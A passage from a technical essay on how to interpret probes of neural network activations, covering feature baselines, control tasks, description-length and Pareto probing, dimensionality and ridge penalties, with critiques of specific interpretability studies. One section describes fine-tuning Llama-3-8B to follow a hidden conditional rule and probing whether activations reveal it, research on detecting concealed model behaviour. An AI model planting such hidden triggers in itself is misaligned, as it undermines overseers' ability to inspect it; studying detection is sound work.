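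A probe might succeed because the activations repeat the observations and the probe itself combines them into the answer. To check this for Llama 3.1 70B, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the observations: the payoffs and actions of every round, the payoff matrix, the round number and, when the target was the type, the descriptions of the two candidates. They trained, tuned and tested it on the same data splits as the activation probe.

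The baseline did nearly as well as the activations on the opponent's strategy, but it stayed at chance on the equilibrium and the type, where the activations did well above chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model itself transforms the observations into an estimate of the hidden quantity.

The baseline's failure on those two targets follows from the algebra, whatever the network does. Let the first player's payoffs be a and b for playing A against A and B, and c and d for playing B against A and B. In a zero-sum game where neither player can settle on a single action, the equilibrium probabilities of A are

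(d − c) / (a − b − c + d)

for the first player and

(d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

for the second.

The payoffs came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10. If every payoff x becomes 10 − x, the numerator and denominator of each fraction change sign and both probabilities stay the same, but each payoff moves to the other side of its average. So across many games, no payoff correlates with either probability, and the best linear predictor gives the same answer every time. A linear predictor also has trouble with the opponent's type, because the opponent's moves reveal the type only when compared with the candidate strategies, and a linear predictor can only add the two together.

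A nonlinear baseline would have done much better. Squares and pairwise products alone would beat chance on the equilibrium, because the first player's probability of A exceeds one half exactly when (d − c)² is greater than (a − b)². An informed analyst could go further and write down the answers:

- For the equilibrium, two columns containing the fractions above, one for each player, are exact.
- For the strategy, the experimenters drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly. After n plays of A in T rounds, the best estimate is (n + 1)/(T + 2). Under the loss that they used to train the probes, nothing computed from the prompt can beat this on average, so the activations' small lead would disappear.
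- For the type, in the version where the prompt states both candidate strategies, the best single column adds up, over all rounds, the logarithm of how much likelier the observed move is under one strategy than under the other. Sobotka and colleagues use these same log ratios in a separate experiment, on whether the models update their estimates as Bayes' rule requires.

So a well-chosen baseline would have matched or beaten the activations on all three targets, with two columns for the equilibrium and one for each of the others. This wouldn't refute the conclusion that the network transforms its inputs, because it received payoffs and moves, not these columns, and a linear probe on its activations still recovered the equilibrium and the type. But the better baseline would rule out any claim that the network represents these quantities in fewer dimensions than explicit features can. The linear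 baseline is the right control for whether the activations merely repeat the observations, but it can't show whether the activations are compact. It also can't separate what the network learned in training from what random nonlinear layers would have produced.

### A baseline for confabulation

The rival explanation in Kazei was that the probe learns about the question instead of the model. In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, was given 784 factual questions. Of these, 296 were about facts from before the model's training data ended (143 well-known and 153 obscure), and 488 were about later events. The model answered 30% correctly, refused 19%, and confabulated on the remaining 51%, meaning it gave fluent, confident answers that were wrong.

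Kazei recorded the 2,048 activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. The probe was a linear classifier fitted to the 16 leading principal components of these activations. The four baselines were TF-IDF, the eight surface features, those eight plus the question's domain (science, history, culture or cinema), and those eight plus both the domain and the category (well-known, obscure or later). The table's scores are percentages of held-out questions classified correctly, and its last column is in percentage points.

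| Target | Questions | Most common answer | Best prompt baseline | Activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be correct? | 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| The same, earlier events only | 296 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| The same, obscure questions only | 153 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Is the question about a later event? | 784 | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |
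| Will the model refuse or confabulate? | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| The same, later events only | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

The correctness probe appears to beat the most common answer by 12.4 points, but the prompt features account for 10 of those points. The remaining 2.4 are doubtful because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the activations when there is no real difference. The negative result for obscure questions is no more certain, since the probe's accuracy on them varied by about 6 points across parts of the data.

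The best baseline for correctness includes the category, which is a person's judgement of how hard the question is and was not computed from the text. Without the category, the best baseline scores 77.9 and the activations' lead grows to 4.5 points. Including it is fair if the claim is that the activations reveal something about individual questions beyond their general difficulty, but too strict if the claim is only that they reveal more than the wording does.

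The probe for refusals has a clearer lead, about four times as large as the variation between parts of the data. But this signal is probably not an intermediate quantity in the sense used here. Nearly all of the refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for possible next words, the ten highest were all versions of "as". The probe worked best at the last layer, which has to contain information about how the answer will begin because a single linear step turns its activations into the scores for the first word.

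The activations take 16 components, about as many as the 15 or so columns in the best baseline, which includes domain and category. They look very compact beside TF-IDF, which has a column for nearly every word or word pair that occurs in at least two questions. That comparison is misleading because the eight surface features predict correctness slightly better than TF-IDF does, at 77.3 against 76.7.

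Kazei's further tests show that the lead over baselines of this kind isn't always small. On balanced samples from two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, the leads were 4.4 and 9.6 points. Qwen3-4B is larger than both models, but its lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference. For refusal, the lead also varied by model. On the original questions, it was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama, which is within the noise.

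### Differences between datasets

To find out whether a model saw a benchmark during training, researchers sometimes train a probe to separate the benchmark's questions from similar ones the model can't have seen. They treat success as a sign that the model remembers the benchmark, but any difference in topic or style between the two sets also lets the probe succeed.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work showing that when the two sets come from different periods, a classifier can often tell them apart without querying the model. An earlier probe on activations scored 69.8 on sets from different periods, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 54.0 and 51.9 when both sets came from the same dataset. The models in the same-dataset test had seen the benchmark only once or twice, so weaker memory may explain part of the drop.

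To account for the surface differences, Braun built a baseline from them and measured how far the probe exceeded it, using simulations in which the model had no memory of the benchmark. The false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many control features the analyst included. Braun therefore switched to measuring how the excess changes from layer to layer, so that a constant error in the baseline cancels out.

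On real models, this correction was also uncertain. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random divisions of the data, its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the distribution used to judge significance. Allowing for this raised the p-value of the only apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. In any comparison with a feature baseline, the baseline's score is also an estimate, so an error bar that treats it as exact is too narrow.

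It is safer to construct the data so that the rival explanation can't work. Braun requires that someone who sees only the text can't guess which set an item came from. Randomly dividing one pool of questions before training meets this requirement exactly. Sion used a similar idea in a follow-up to the experiment on unchosen branches. The two graphs in each pair had the same model choice and the same vectors for the two possible answers, but different right answers. A decoder using only the choice and those vectors would therefore be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better (p = 0.18).

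### Choosing the baseline in advance

The experimenter should choose the features before seeing how the activations score, because the choice can change the conclusion. The steps below combine Sion's preregistered design with precautions that follow from the other studies.

1. Write down the claim and the rival explanation. To show that the activations hold a nonlinear function of the input, a linear probe on the raw inputs is a sufficient baseline. To show that an encoding is compact, the baseline must include the shortest list that an informed analyst can devise.
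2. Try to read the target directly from the input. Sion's first target was the final state on the branch that the model didn't choose. A check of 300 trial graphs found that it always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so Sion replaced the target before recording any activations.
3. Derive a formula for the target if there is one, and include the quantities in it as columns. If there isn't, choose an expansion and fix its degree.
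4. Remove constant and duplicate columns, put the rest on a common scale, and record the baseline's width and effective dimension.
5. Give both sides the same type of probe, the same divisions of the data and the same amount of tuning. Choose the layer, the strength of any penalty on the weights and the best baseline on validation data, not on the test data.
6. Decide which differences to report and how large they must be. For a claim of compactness, include the separate scores and the conditional gains in both directions. Sion required the probe to beat four baselines, with the lower end of a 95% interval above zero for each. The baselines used the average embedding of the prompt, shuffled targets, text features with the model's choice, and elimination of the states that other probes had identified.
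7. Refit the baseline as well as the probe when estimating uncertainty, and keep related examples together. Sion made 16 variants of each graph and never divided them between training and test data.
8. Open the test data once. If someone later thinks of a better feature, add it and label the new comparison exploratory.

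## How much of the work does the probe do itself?

A good baseline isn't enough, because a strong enough probe can compute the target from the raw input without the network. For the twenty signs, a probe with one hidden layer of 20 neurons can do the whole calculation of y, so its R-squared on the raw signs can reach 1. It also reaches 1 on the network's second hidden layer. An experimenter who used only this probe couldn't tell which vector contains y already computed and which contains only the signs needed to compute it.

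Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### Two probes on the same baseline

A linear and a nonlinear probe are more informative as a pair. On the feature baseline, the linear probe's score is what a weighted sum of the features can achieve, and the gap between it and the nonlinear probe's score is the part of the target that takes further computation. If a linear probe on the activations closes the gap, the network has already done that computation. As a share of the gap, this is

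(linear on activations − linear on baseline) / (nonlinear on baseline − linear on baseline).

For the twenty signs, the gap can range from 0 to 1. If a layer held only five of the ten products, a linear probe would get an R-squared of 0.5, so by this measure the network would have done half the computation.

The measure is rough because it captures a difference in score rather than an amount of computation. For the two coin flips in the last section, the gap is as wide as it can be, although two neurons are enough to close it. A narrow gap can also mislead, because the nonlinear probe may fail to learn the target. If the target were the product of all twenty signs, a nonlinear probe trained on a few thousand examples would probably score near 0, like the linear one, and there would seem to be nothing to compute.

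The share can also exceed 1. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. As a baseline, they passed word embeddings through a network with random weights. On this baseline, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) was right 79.9% of the time, and a probe with one hidden layer was right 86.5% of the time. The bilinear probe reached 89.7% on the first layer of ELMo, so switching to ELMo improved its accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with the 6.6 points gained by using the nonlinear probe on the baseline. This is probably because ELMo was trained on 5.5 billion words, and the nonlinear probe on about 40,000 sentences.

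### When the target is hard to compute

The case for crediting the network gets stronger as the target gets harder to compute. Suppose the input is the product of two large primes, and a linear probe on the activations reliably predicts the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3, even for numbers that were not in its training data. Nobody knows a quick way to find that remainder without factoring the number, which a weighted sum can't do, so the network must have done nearly all of the work. The probe's weighted sum may still be one step of the calculation. If the calculation takes ten layers, the network may have done nine. The network also might not represent the remainder directly, but instead represent the prime in a form from which the probe can compute the remainder.

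The weak point is the word "hard", because a problem can be hard in general and still have an easy rule of thumb that works for most of the inputs in a dataset. In the knapsack problem, for example, the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With ten items there are 1,024 possible sets. But a probe that picks an item whenever its value exceeds some multiple of its weight will get many of the items right, and that rule needs only a weighted sum of value and weight. Because the experimenter trains the probe on the correct answers, it will learn such a shortcut if there is one.

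*An experiment on hidden cognition* tested the argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a rule that was meant to leave few shortcuts. Each prompt listed some facts about a user and asked for a short explanation of a topic. Whether the rule applied depended on a different fact for each kind of user:

- for employed men, whether they had a doctorate
- for other men, whether they were married
- for women with a premium account, whether their connection was secure
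- for other women, whether their age was anything but 45.

The rule applied to half of the examples. Before any fine-tuning, when the model had not been trained on the rule, a linear probe at the best layer was right 74% of the time. The write-up attributes this accuracy to single facts, such as gender, that correlate with the rule.

A probe could be right about 80% of the time even if the activations held only the separate facts. It would answer "no" for every man. For women, it would add 2 for a secure connection and 1 for an age other than 45, subtract 1 for a premium account, and answer "yes" if the total was at least 1. All of this fits into one weighted sum, so the 74% needs no computation by the network beyond reading the prompt. But no weighted sum of the separate facts can be right every time, because one fact determines whether another matters.

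The experiment then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples to include the word "surprise" or a variant of it in its explanation whenever the rule applied. The model learned to do this with about 99% accuracy, and the linear probe now reached 100% at layer 13 of 32. This result supports the argument, because the probe couldn't reach 100% if the model represented only the separate facts. When more training removed the behaviour, the probe's accuracy fell to about 90%, and after 10,000 such examples it was still about 85%. These intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because the model might have been computing part of the rule or only representing the relevant facts more strongly than before. The write-up calls the experiment mostly uninformative and suggests using made-up facts next time, which the model wouldn't otherwise need to represent.

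### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

In enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the inputs, so a shortcut doesn't have to be a real regularity. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many dimensions this takes.

Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie on one hyperplane through the origin. Then the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

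C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + ... + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The proof adds one point at a time. A labelling that a hyperplane can separate always extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because tilting that hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows.

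When N is at most d, the bracket contains every term of its row of Pascal's triangle and the count is 2^N, so a linear classifier can fit every labelling. When N is 2d, the bracket contains exactly half of the row, and the classifier can fit half of the labellings. The fraction it can fit falls sharply around this point. In 100 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost every labelling of 150 points, but fewer than one in a thousand labellings of 250. An intercept counts as one more dimension.

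A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, often more than the number of examples in a probing dataset. When it does, a probe can always fit the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels are. Cover's result concerns only this fit, so evidence that the probe has found something real has to come from new examples.

### The 107-dimension feature

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 3 27B in which each layer mixes in some of its own output from the previous position. The network can also make up to four passes through its layers before producing each token. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, extra passes corrected some answers and spoiled others. Aviss claims that 107 of the 5,376 dimensions at layer 15 already show, at the first token of the answer, whether another pass per token would turn a right answer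 into a wrong one. He uses Cover's result to defend this claim.

The probe had ten hidden neurons and 53,781 parameters. Its training data was 357 examples from the 121 questions that the model got right at some number of passes. Of these examples, 68, from 48 questions, were labelled "must halt" and the other 289 "safe". The model got the remaining 77 questions wrong whatever the number of passes, so the training data included every question on which the probe could make a difference. When the probe chose the number of passes, the model answered 117 questions correctly, compared with 101 when it always made one pass, and the probe never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

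Aviss recognises that the probe might have memorised the questions but cites Cover's result as one reason to doubt it. The probe's last step is a linear classifier on ten numbers, which can fit every labelling of at most 11 points, far fewer than the 48 questions. This bound is weak evidence against memorisation because training also chose the ten numbers. Aviss acknowledges that the first layer could add capacity but argues that the probe behaves almost linearly. If so, it is close to a linear classifier on all 5,376 dimensions, which can fit any labelling of 357 points in general position.

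The 107 dimensions came from a procedure in two stages:

1. Aviss ranked the 5,376 dimensions by the size of the trained probe's weights on them, kept the top K, and set the others to zero without retraining. The smallest K that reproduced the original result exactly (117 right, none spoiled, four missed chances to improve an answer) was 761. The scores didn't improve steadily with K. At K = 1,500, only 99 answers were right, and 22 that had been right were spoiled.
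2. Starting from the 761, Aviss set one dimension at a time to zero, beginning with the least important. If the result stayed exactly the same, the dimension stayed at zero. This removed 654 dimensions and left 107.

Both stages used the same 198 questions to decide what to keep. Aviss then trained a linear probe on the 107 dimensions and tested it by leaving out one of the 48 must-halt questions at a time. It classified 39 of the 48 correctly, compared with 29 for the original probe on the full state. Aviss takes the higher figure as evidence that the feature is real and can be read linearly. However, every question left out of the training had already helped to choose the 107 dimensions.

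That kind of leak can produce a high score even when the features carry no information about the labels. If we have 357 examples with random labels, half of each kind, and 5,376 features of pure noise, the 107 features that correlate best with the labels will each have a correlation of about 0.14 by chance. We can then leave out one example at a time, use the others to decide whether each of the 107 features should count for or against a label, and add up the votes. The sum classifies about 93% of the left-out examples correctly, although it would be right only half the time on new examples. Aviss's selection worked differently, so the 93% figure doesn't apply to it, but the comparison of 39 with 29 is still unreliable. A fair test would repeat the ranking and pruning each time without the left-out question. Another test would shuffle the labels among the questions many times, rerun the entire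 procedure after each shuffle, and count how often it reaches 39.

The 29 out of 48 doesn't have this leak because it comes from probes trained on the full state. Its significance depends on how often an uninformative probe would call an unseen question "must halt". Aviss uses 37.3%, the rate at which the fully trained probe gave that answer across all 357 examples, and gets p = 0.0009. But that rate comes mostly from examples the probe had learned to call "safe". Training gave the two labels equal weight, and the probe halts at an estimated probability of only 0.3, so an uninformative probe might well halt on half or more of the unseen questions. At one half, p is about 0.10. The false-alarm rate on safe questions left out of training would settle this. Layer 15 was also chosen partly because, of the four layers with a leave-one-out result, it was the only one whose result was significant.

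The evidence for a signal in the full state is suggestive. The number 107 is less informative than it seems, because it counts the dimensions of the layer-15 state that one trained probe needed to reproduce its own results. A linear probe on those dimensions still reads the answer from a single direction.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure a probe's ability to memorise by giving it a task on which nothing else helps. They first did this for parts of speech:

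1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on other sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. They call the difference selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The table gives the results on the first layer of ELMo, in percent. The last three rows show probes that Hewitt and Liang made smaller to raise selectivity, by limiting the rank of the weights or the number of hidden neurons.

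| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, smaller | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, smaller | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, smaller | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Results on the real tags alone gave no basis for choosing between these probes. Dropout, which switches off random coordinates during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it hardly changed the selectivity of the nonlinear ones.

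Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise at the first layer, which helps the probe guess their tags. The conditional gains in the last section are consistent with this, since about half of the second layer's apparent loss disappeared once the baseline included the word itself.

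*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that a probe that predicts random tags must have learned them itself. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.5% on the random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by that gap, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. A representation may contain the information needed to predict labels even when they are random.

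Control tasks have a more basic limit for claims about compression, because they measure a probe's ability to memorize, not its ability to calculate. Suppose the experimenter gave each combination of the twenty signs a random label. There are over a million combinations, so few would occur in both the training and the test data, and every probe would do badly on the control. The nonlinear probe on the raw signs would then look perfectly selective, even though it did all of the computation itself.

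### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message has to pay for that too. Their simpler scheme, the online code, pays indirectly:

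1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, which is log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the agreed probe on those labels and so end up with identical copies.
4. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block of labels. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits.
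5. Both retrain on everything sent so far and go on to the next block, with the total about doubling each time, until all the labels have arrived.

If a probe needs many examples to learn the task, many of the labels take nearly as many bits to send as they would without it, so the total code length reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how quickly it got there. Voita and Titov's second scheme, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and adds them to the bits needed to send the labels given those weights. It treats each weight as uncertain, so a weight that needs little precision takes few bits to send.

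They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with one of the least selective probes in the table above, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The online code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
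| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The variational code gives the same ordering throughout.

Unlike accuracy, description length can distinguish the wide and narrow encodings of the twenty signs. A linear probe on all 190 pairwise products has 191 parameters, counting the intercept, and needs about as many examples before its predictions are exact. Since y has eleven possible values, sending that many labels without using the probe's predictions takes about 660 bits. A probe on the ten right products needs 11 examples, or about 38 bits, and one on the second hidden layer needs two, or about 7 bits. All three probes end with an R-squared of 1. The description length still depends on the analyst's list of features and on how the probe learns.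 A probe that favours few nonzero weights could find the ten products among the 190 from far fewer examples.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the variational code depends on a prior over the weights, which the experimenter can choose to favour one probe over another. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. The experimenter fits many probes to one representation, plots accuracy against complexity, and keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both. These probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, and the area under it up to a fixed complexity limit summarises the representation in one number.

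For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by the sum of its singular values, a smoother version of rank. For any probe, they also train it on shuffled labels and count how many it can memorise.

Their results are a reason not to choose the simplest probe. On two common grammatical tasks, very simple probes did best on a one-hot code, which has a separate column for every word in the vocabulary and no information about context. By that standard, the one-hot code would contain more grammar than BERT, a conclusion they call nonsensical. This happens because the word itself is the best clue in these tasks, and a very simple probe can use little else. A preference for simple probes can therefore favor an extremely wide baseline, because the rank of the weights doesn't measure how many columns they read. The gap between BERT-like representations and word embeddings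 was much wider in full dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover the structure of the whole sentence.

There is also a case for using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued that a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate of how much information a representation has about a target. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also cite the argument that most networks aren't trained to make information linearly separable, so a linear probe may miss information that is there. Hewitt and Liang's results partly support this, because their most accurate probe for grammatical dependencies was nonlinear even after they tuned the probes for selectivity.

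This argument is right if the question is whether the information is present. By that standard, though, the raw input does at least as well as any layer, so no result could show that the network had computed anything. A claim of compact encoding is about the form the information takes, so testing it requires a limit on the probe. The experimenter should fix that limit before comparing the activations with the baseline.

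### Controls in recent studies

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, much as Hewitt and Liang did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity. It takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target, but that inference is too strong when the probe can calculate the target itself.

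*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so position is as predictive as before but nothing else is. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

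## What if the activations and the baseline differ in number of dimensions?

A comparison is unfair if one side has many more columns, even when both sides use the same type of probe. A linear probe has one weight per column, so it can combine 4,096 numbers from a language model's activations but only eight from a baseline of eight features. The wider side benefits if its extra columns contain information about the target that the other side lacks, but it is also at a disadvantage because its probe has to estimate more weights from the same examples. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the number of examples, and neither effect shows what the network has computed.

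### The cost of extra weights

Suppose the target is a weighted sum of D independent Gaussian features plus noise of variance s. A probe that knew the right weights would have an average squared error of s on new inputs. Least squares has to estimate the weights from n examples, and the noise in those examples makes every estimate slightly wrong. If each feature has variance 1, the average squared error in each weight is s/(n − D − 1), and these errors add up on a new input. The expected excess error is therefore

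s × D / (n − D − 1).

Adding s to this gives the formula used earlier for a padded list of features. The denominator is smaller than n because independent features still correlate by chance in a finite sample, which makes it harder to separate their weights. As D approaches n, the excess grows without limit.

With 300 examples, the penalty for using 190 features is (190/109)s, or about 1.74s, compared with about 0.003s for one feature. With 10,000 examples, the penalty for 190 features falls to about 0.02s.

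We can see this effect in the twenty signs by adding noise of variance 5 to y. Since y has variance 10 without the noise, no probe can exceed an R-squared of 10/15, or 0.67. The table gives the expected R-squared on new inputs for three lists of features. The first contains all 190 pairwise products, the second contains nine of the ten correct products, and the third contains only y without the noise, which is also all that the network's second hidden layer contains. The values are approximate because we calculated them as if the products were independent Gaussian features.

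| Examples | All 190 products | Nine of the right products | y in one column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −6.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With 300 examples, the full list looks almost useless and does much worse than a list that is missing part of the answer, even though a weighted sum of the full list's columns equals y exactly. With 1,000 examples the two lists do about equally well, and with 10,000 the full list is clearly better. An experimenter who tried only 300 examples might conclude that the network had computed something missing from the baseline, when the baseline only needed more examples.

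The same formula shows when extra columns are worth having. If widening a list from D1 to D2 columns lowers the unexplained variance from s1 to s2, the wider list scores better only if

s2 / s1 < (n − D2 − 1) / (n − D1 − 1).

With 300 examples, going from 10 columns to 190 gives the wider side a lead only if the new columns explain at least 62% of what the first 10 left unexplained. With 10,000 examples, they need to explain only 1.8%, so even a weak accidental correlation with the target would be enough.

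### What a penalty changes

Activations often have enough columns for a probe to fit any labels, as in Cover's result, so researchers rarely use plain least squares on them. They usually use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. The probe then uses large weights only where they reduce the error by more than they increase the penalty.

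For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the best penalty is

λ = D × s / V,

where V is the variance in the target that the features explain. In the noisy version of the twenty signs, this is 95 for the 190 products and 0.5 for the single column, once that column is rescaled to variance 1. With 300 examples, the right penalty raises the products' R-squared from 0.09 to about 0.43. A penalty of 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.10, and a penalty of 95 on the single column would lower its score from 0.67 to 0.63. Any shared penalty therefore handicaps at least one side, and the experimenter has to tune it separately for each, using validation data.

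Even with the best penalty, the 190 products perform worse than the single column because ridge regression cannot favour a few large weights over many small ones.

The penalty also depends on the scale of each column. If you multiply a column by 10, the probe needs a weight only a tenth as large, and the penalty on that weight falls to a hundredth. Two layers with the same content but different scales can therefore get different scores with the same λ. Standardising the columns prevents this, but it also amplifies columns that contain mostly noise.

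Ridge regression can change whether the activations or the baseline has the advantage. With n examples, a penalty of λ and uncorrelated columns, it multiplies the least-squares weight on a column of variance v by nv/(nv + λ), so columns with little variance contribute little. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 has 100 directions of variance 1 and 3,996 of variance 0.0001. With 10,000 examples and a penalty of 100, these factors add up to about 140 effective weights. The probe then risks overfitting roughly as much as a least-squares fit on 140 columns, although it can still draw on all 4,096 if tuning favours a smaller penalty.

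Unequal width often favours the activations, which usually have more dimensions, because a well-tuned penalty limits the harm from useless columns but not the benefit from useful ones. Some useful columns may reflect topic or wording that the baseline's author didn't think to include. With few examples or a badly chosen penalty, the difference in width can favour the baseline instead.

### Keeping the leading principal components

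One remedy is to reduce the activations and the baseline to the same number of dimensions, k, before probing. The most common method is to keep the k principal components of each that have the most variance. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so the reduction can't overfit to them.

Its main fault is that the target may depend on directions with little variance. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like such a case in *Beyond Decodability*. They predict the activations from explicit features, the reverse of the usual probe. To measure what a group of features contributes, they leave it out, refit the ridge regression with a newly tuned penalty, and see how much more of the activations' variance goes unexplained. They applied this to a version of wav2vec2, a speech model of width 768, that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker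 identity accounted for nearly all the variance that the features could explain. Leaving out the phonetic features made almost no difference, yet an ordinary linear probe identified speech sounds from the same layers with above-baseline accuracy. Keeping only the leading components could discard the information that this probe uses.

Reducing both the layer and the baseline with principal components can also favor the layer. The 190 products all have the same variance, so the 64 components kept are arbitrary directions, which on average retain 64/190, or 34%, of the variance of y. A layer whose variance lies mostly in a few directions would lose far less. Its lead over the baseline would then partly reflect how its variance is distributed, even if the widths match.

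Shen and colleagues also measured how much a feature group's contribution depends on its number of dimensions. Their lexical features were 100-dimensional context-free word embeddings, while their acoustic features were 25 measurements of the sound. When they reduced the lexical group to its 25 leading components, it kept on average about 57% of its contribution to the original wav2vec2's activations, and with 10 components it kept about 29%. They conclude that a substantial part of the group's contribution reflects its dimensionality rather than its lexical content alone, and they advise caution in ranking different kinds of features.

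The experiment can't fully separate the effect of width from that of content, because discarding components of a word embedding also discards information about words. The 25 components kept were the ones with the most variance in the embeddings, so a better choice of 25 directions might have kept more than 57%. But the result shows that equalizing the widths can change a comparison between 100 columns and 25 by nearly half.

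A feature group with more dimensions doesn't always contribute more. Speaker identity had about 250 columns, one per speaker, which was ten times as many as the acoustic group had. It still contributed less than the acoustic group at every layer of the original wav2vec2 and of a version fine-tuned for speech recognition. The difference in width favoured speaker identity, so it can't explain this result.

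*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) compares networks that predict the properties of molecules. For each of 2,000 small molecules, Steier removed from the activations whatever a linear function of the molecule's chemical composition could predict. Steier then used a ridge probe on the remainder to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between the highest occupied and lowest empty electron orbitals. The R-squared ranged from 0.081 to 0.533 across ten networks. Because the networks' representations had between 128 and 1,008 dimensions, Steier repeated the analysis after using principal components to reduce each one to at most 128. The ranking of the networks stayed the same.

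The original scores already made width an unlikely explanation. PaiNN and DimeNet++ both have 128 dimensions but scored 0.533 and 0.240. Two versions of MACE with 640 dimensions had the lowest scores, 0.101 and 0.081, while ANI-2x, the widest network, scored 0.331. Steier doesn't list the scores after reduction alongside the originals, so it is hard to judge how close any two networks came to swapping ranks. A separate experiment gives ANI-2x a score of 0.327 after reduction, almost the same as before.

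That separate experiment also tested nonlinear probes, one of which reached 0.607 on ANI-2x reduced to 128 dimensions, which kept 99.94% of its variance. In an earlier experiment at full width, Steier had obtained 0.784. The two experiments differed in other ways, including how they removed the effect of composition, so the discarded 0.06% of the variance may not be responsible for the drop. But the near-identical linear scores don't rule out that it is, because a reduction that doesn't hurt a linear probe may still hurt a nonlinear one.

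The same caution applies to *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether activations distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones. The paper reduced the activations of two large language models to 64 principal components. One of its datasets had only 384 training examples, fewer than either model has dimensions, so a linear classifier could have fitted almost any labels at full width but not with 64 components.

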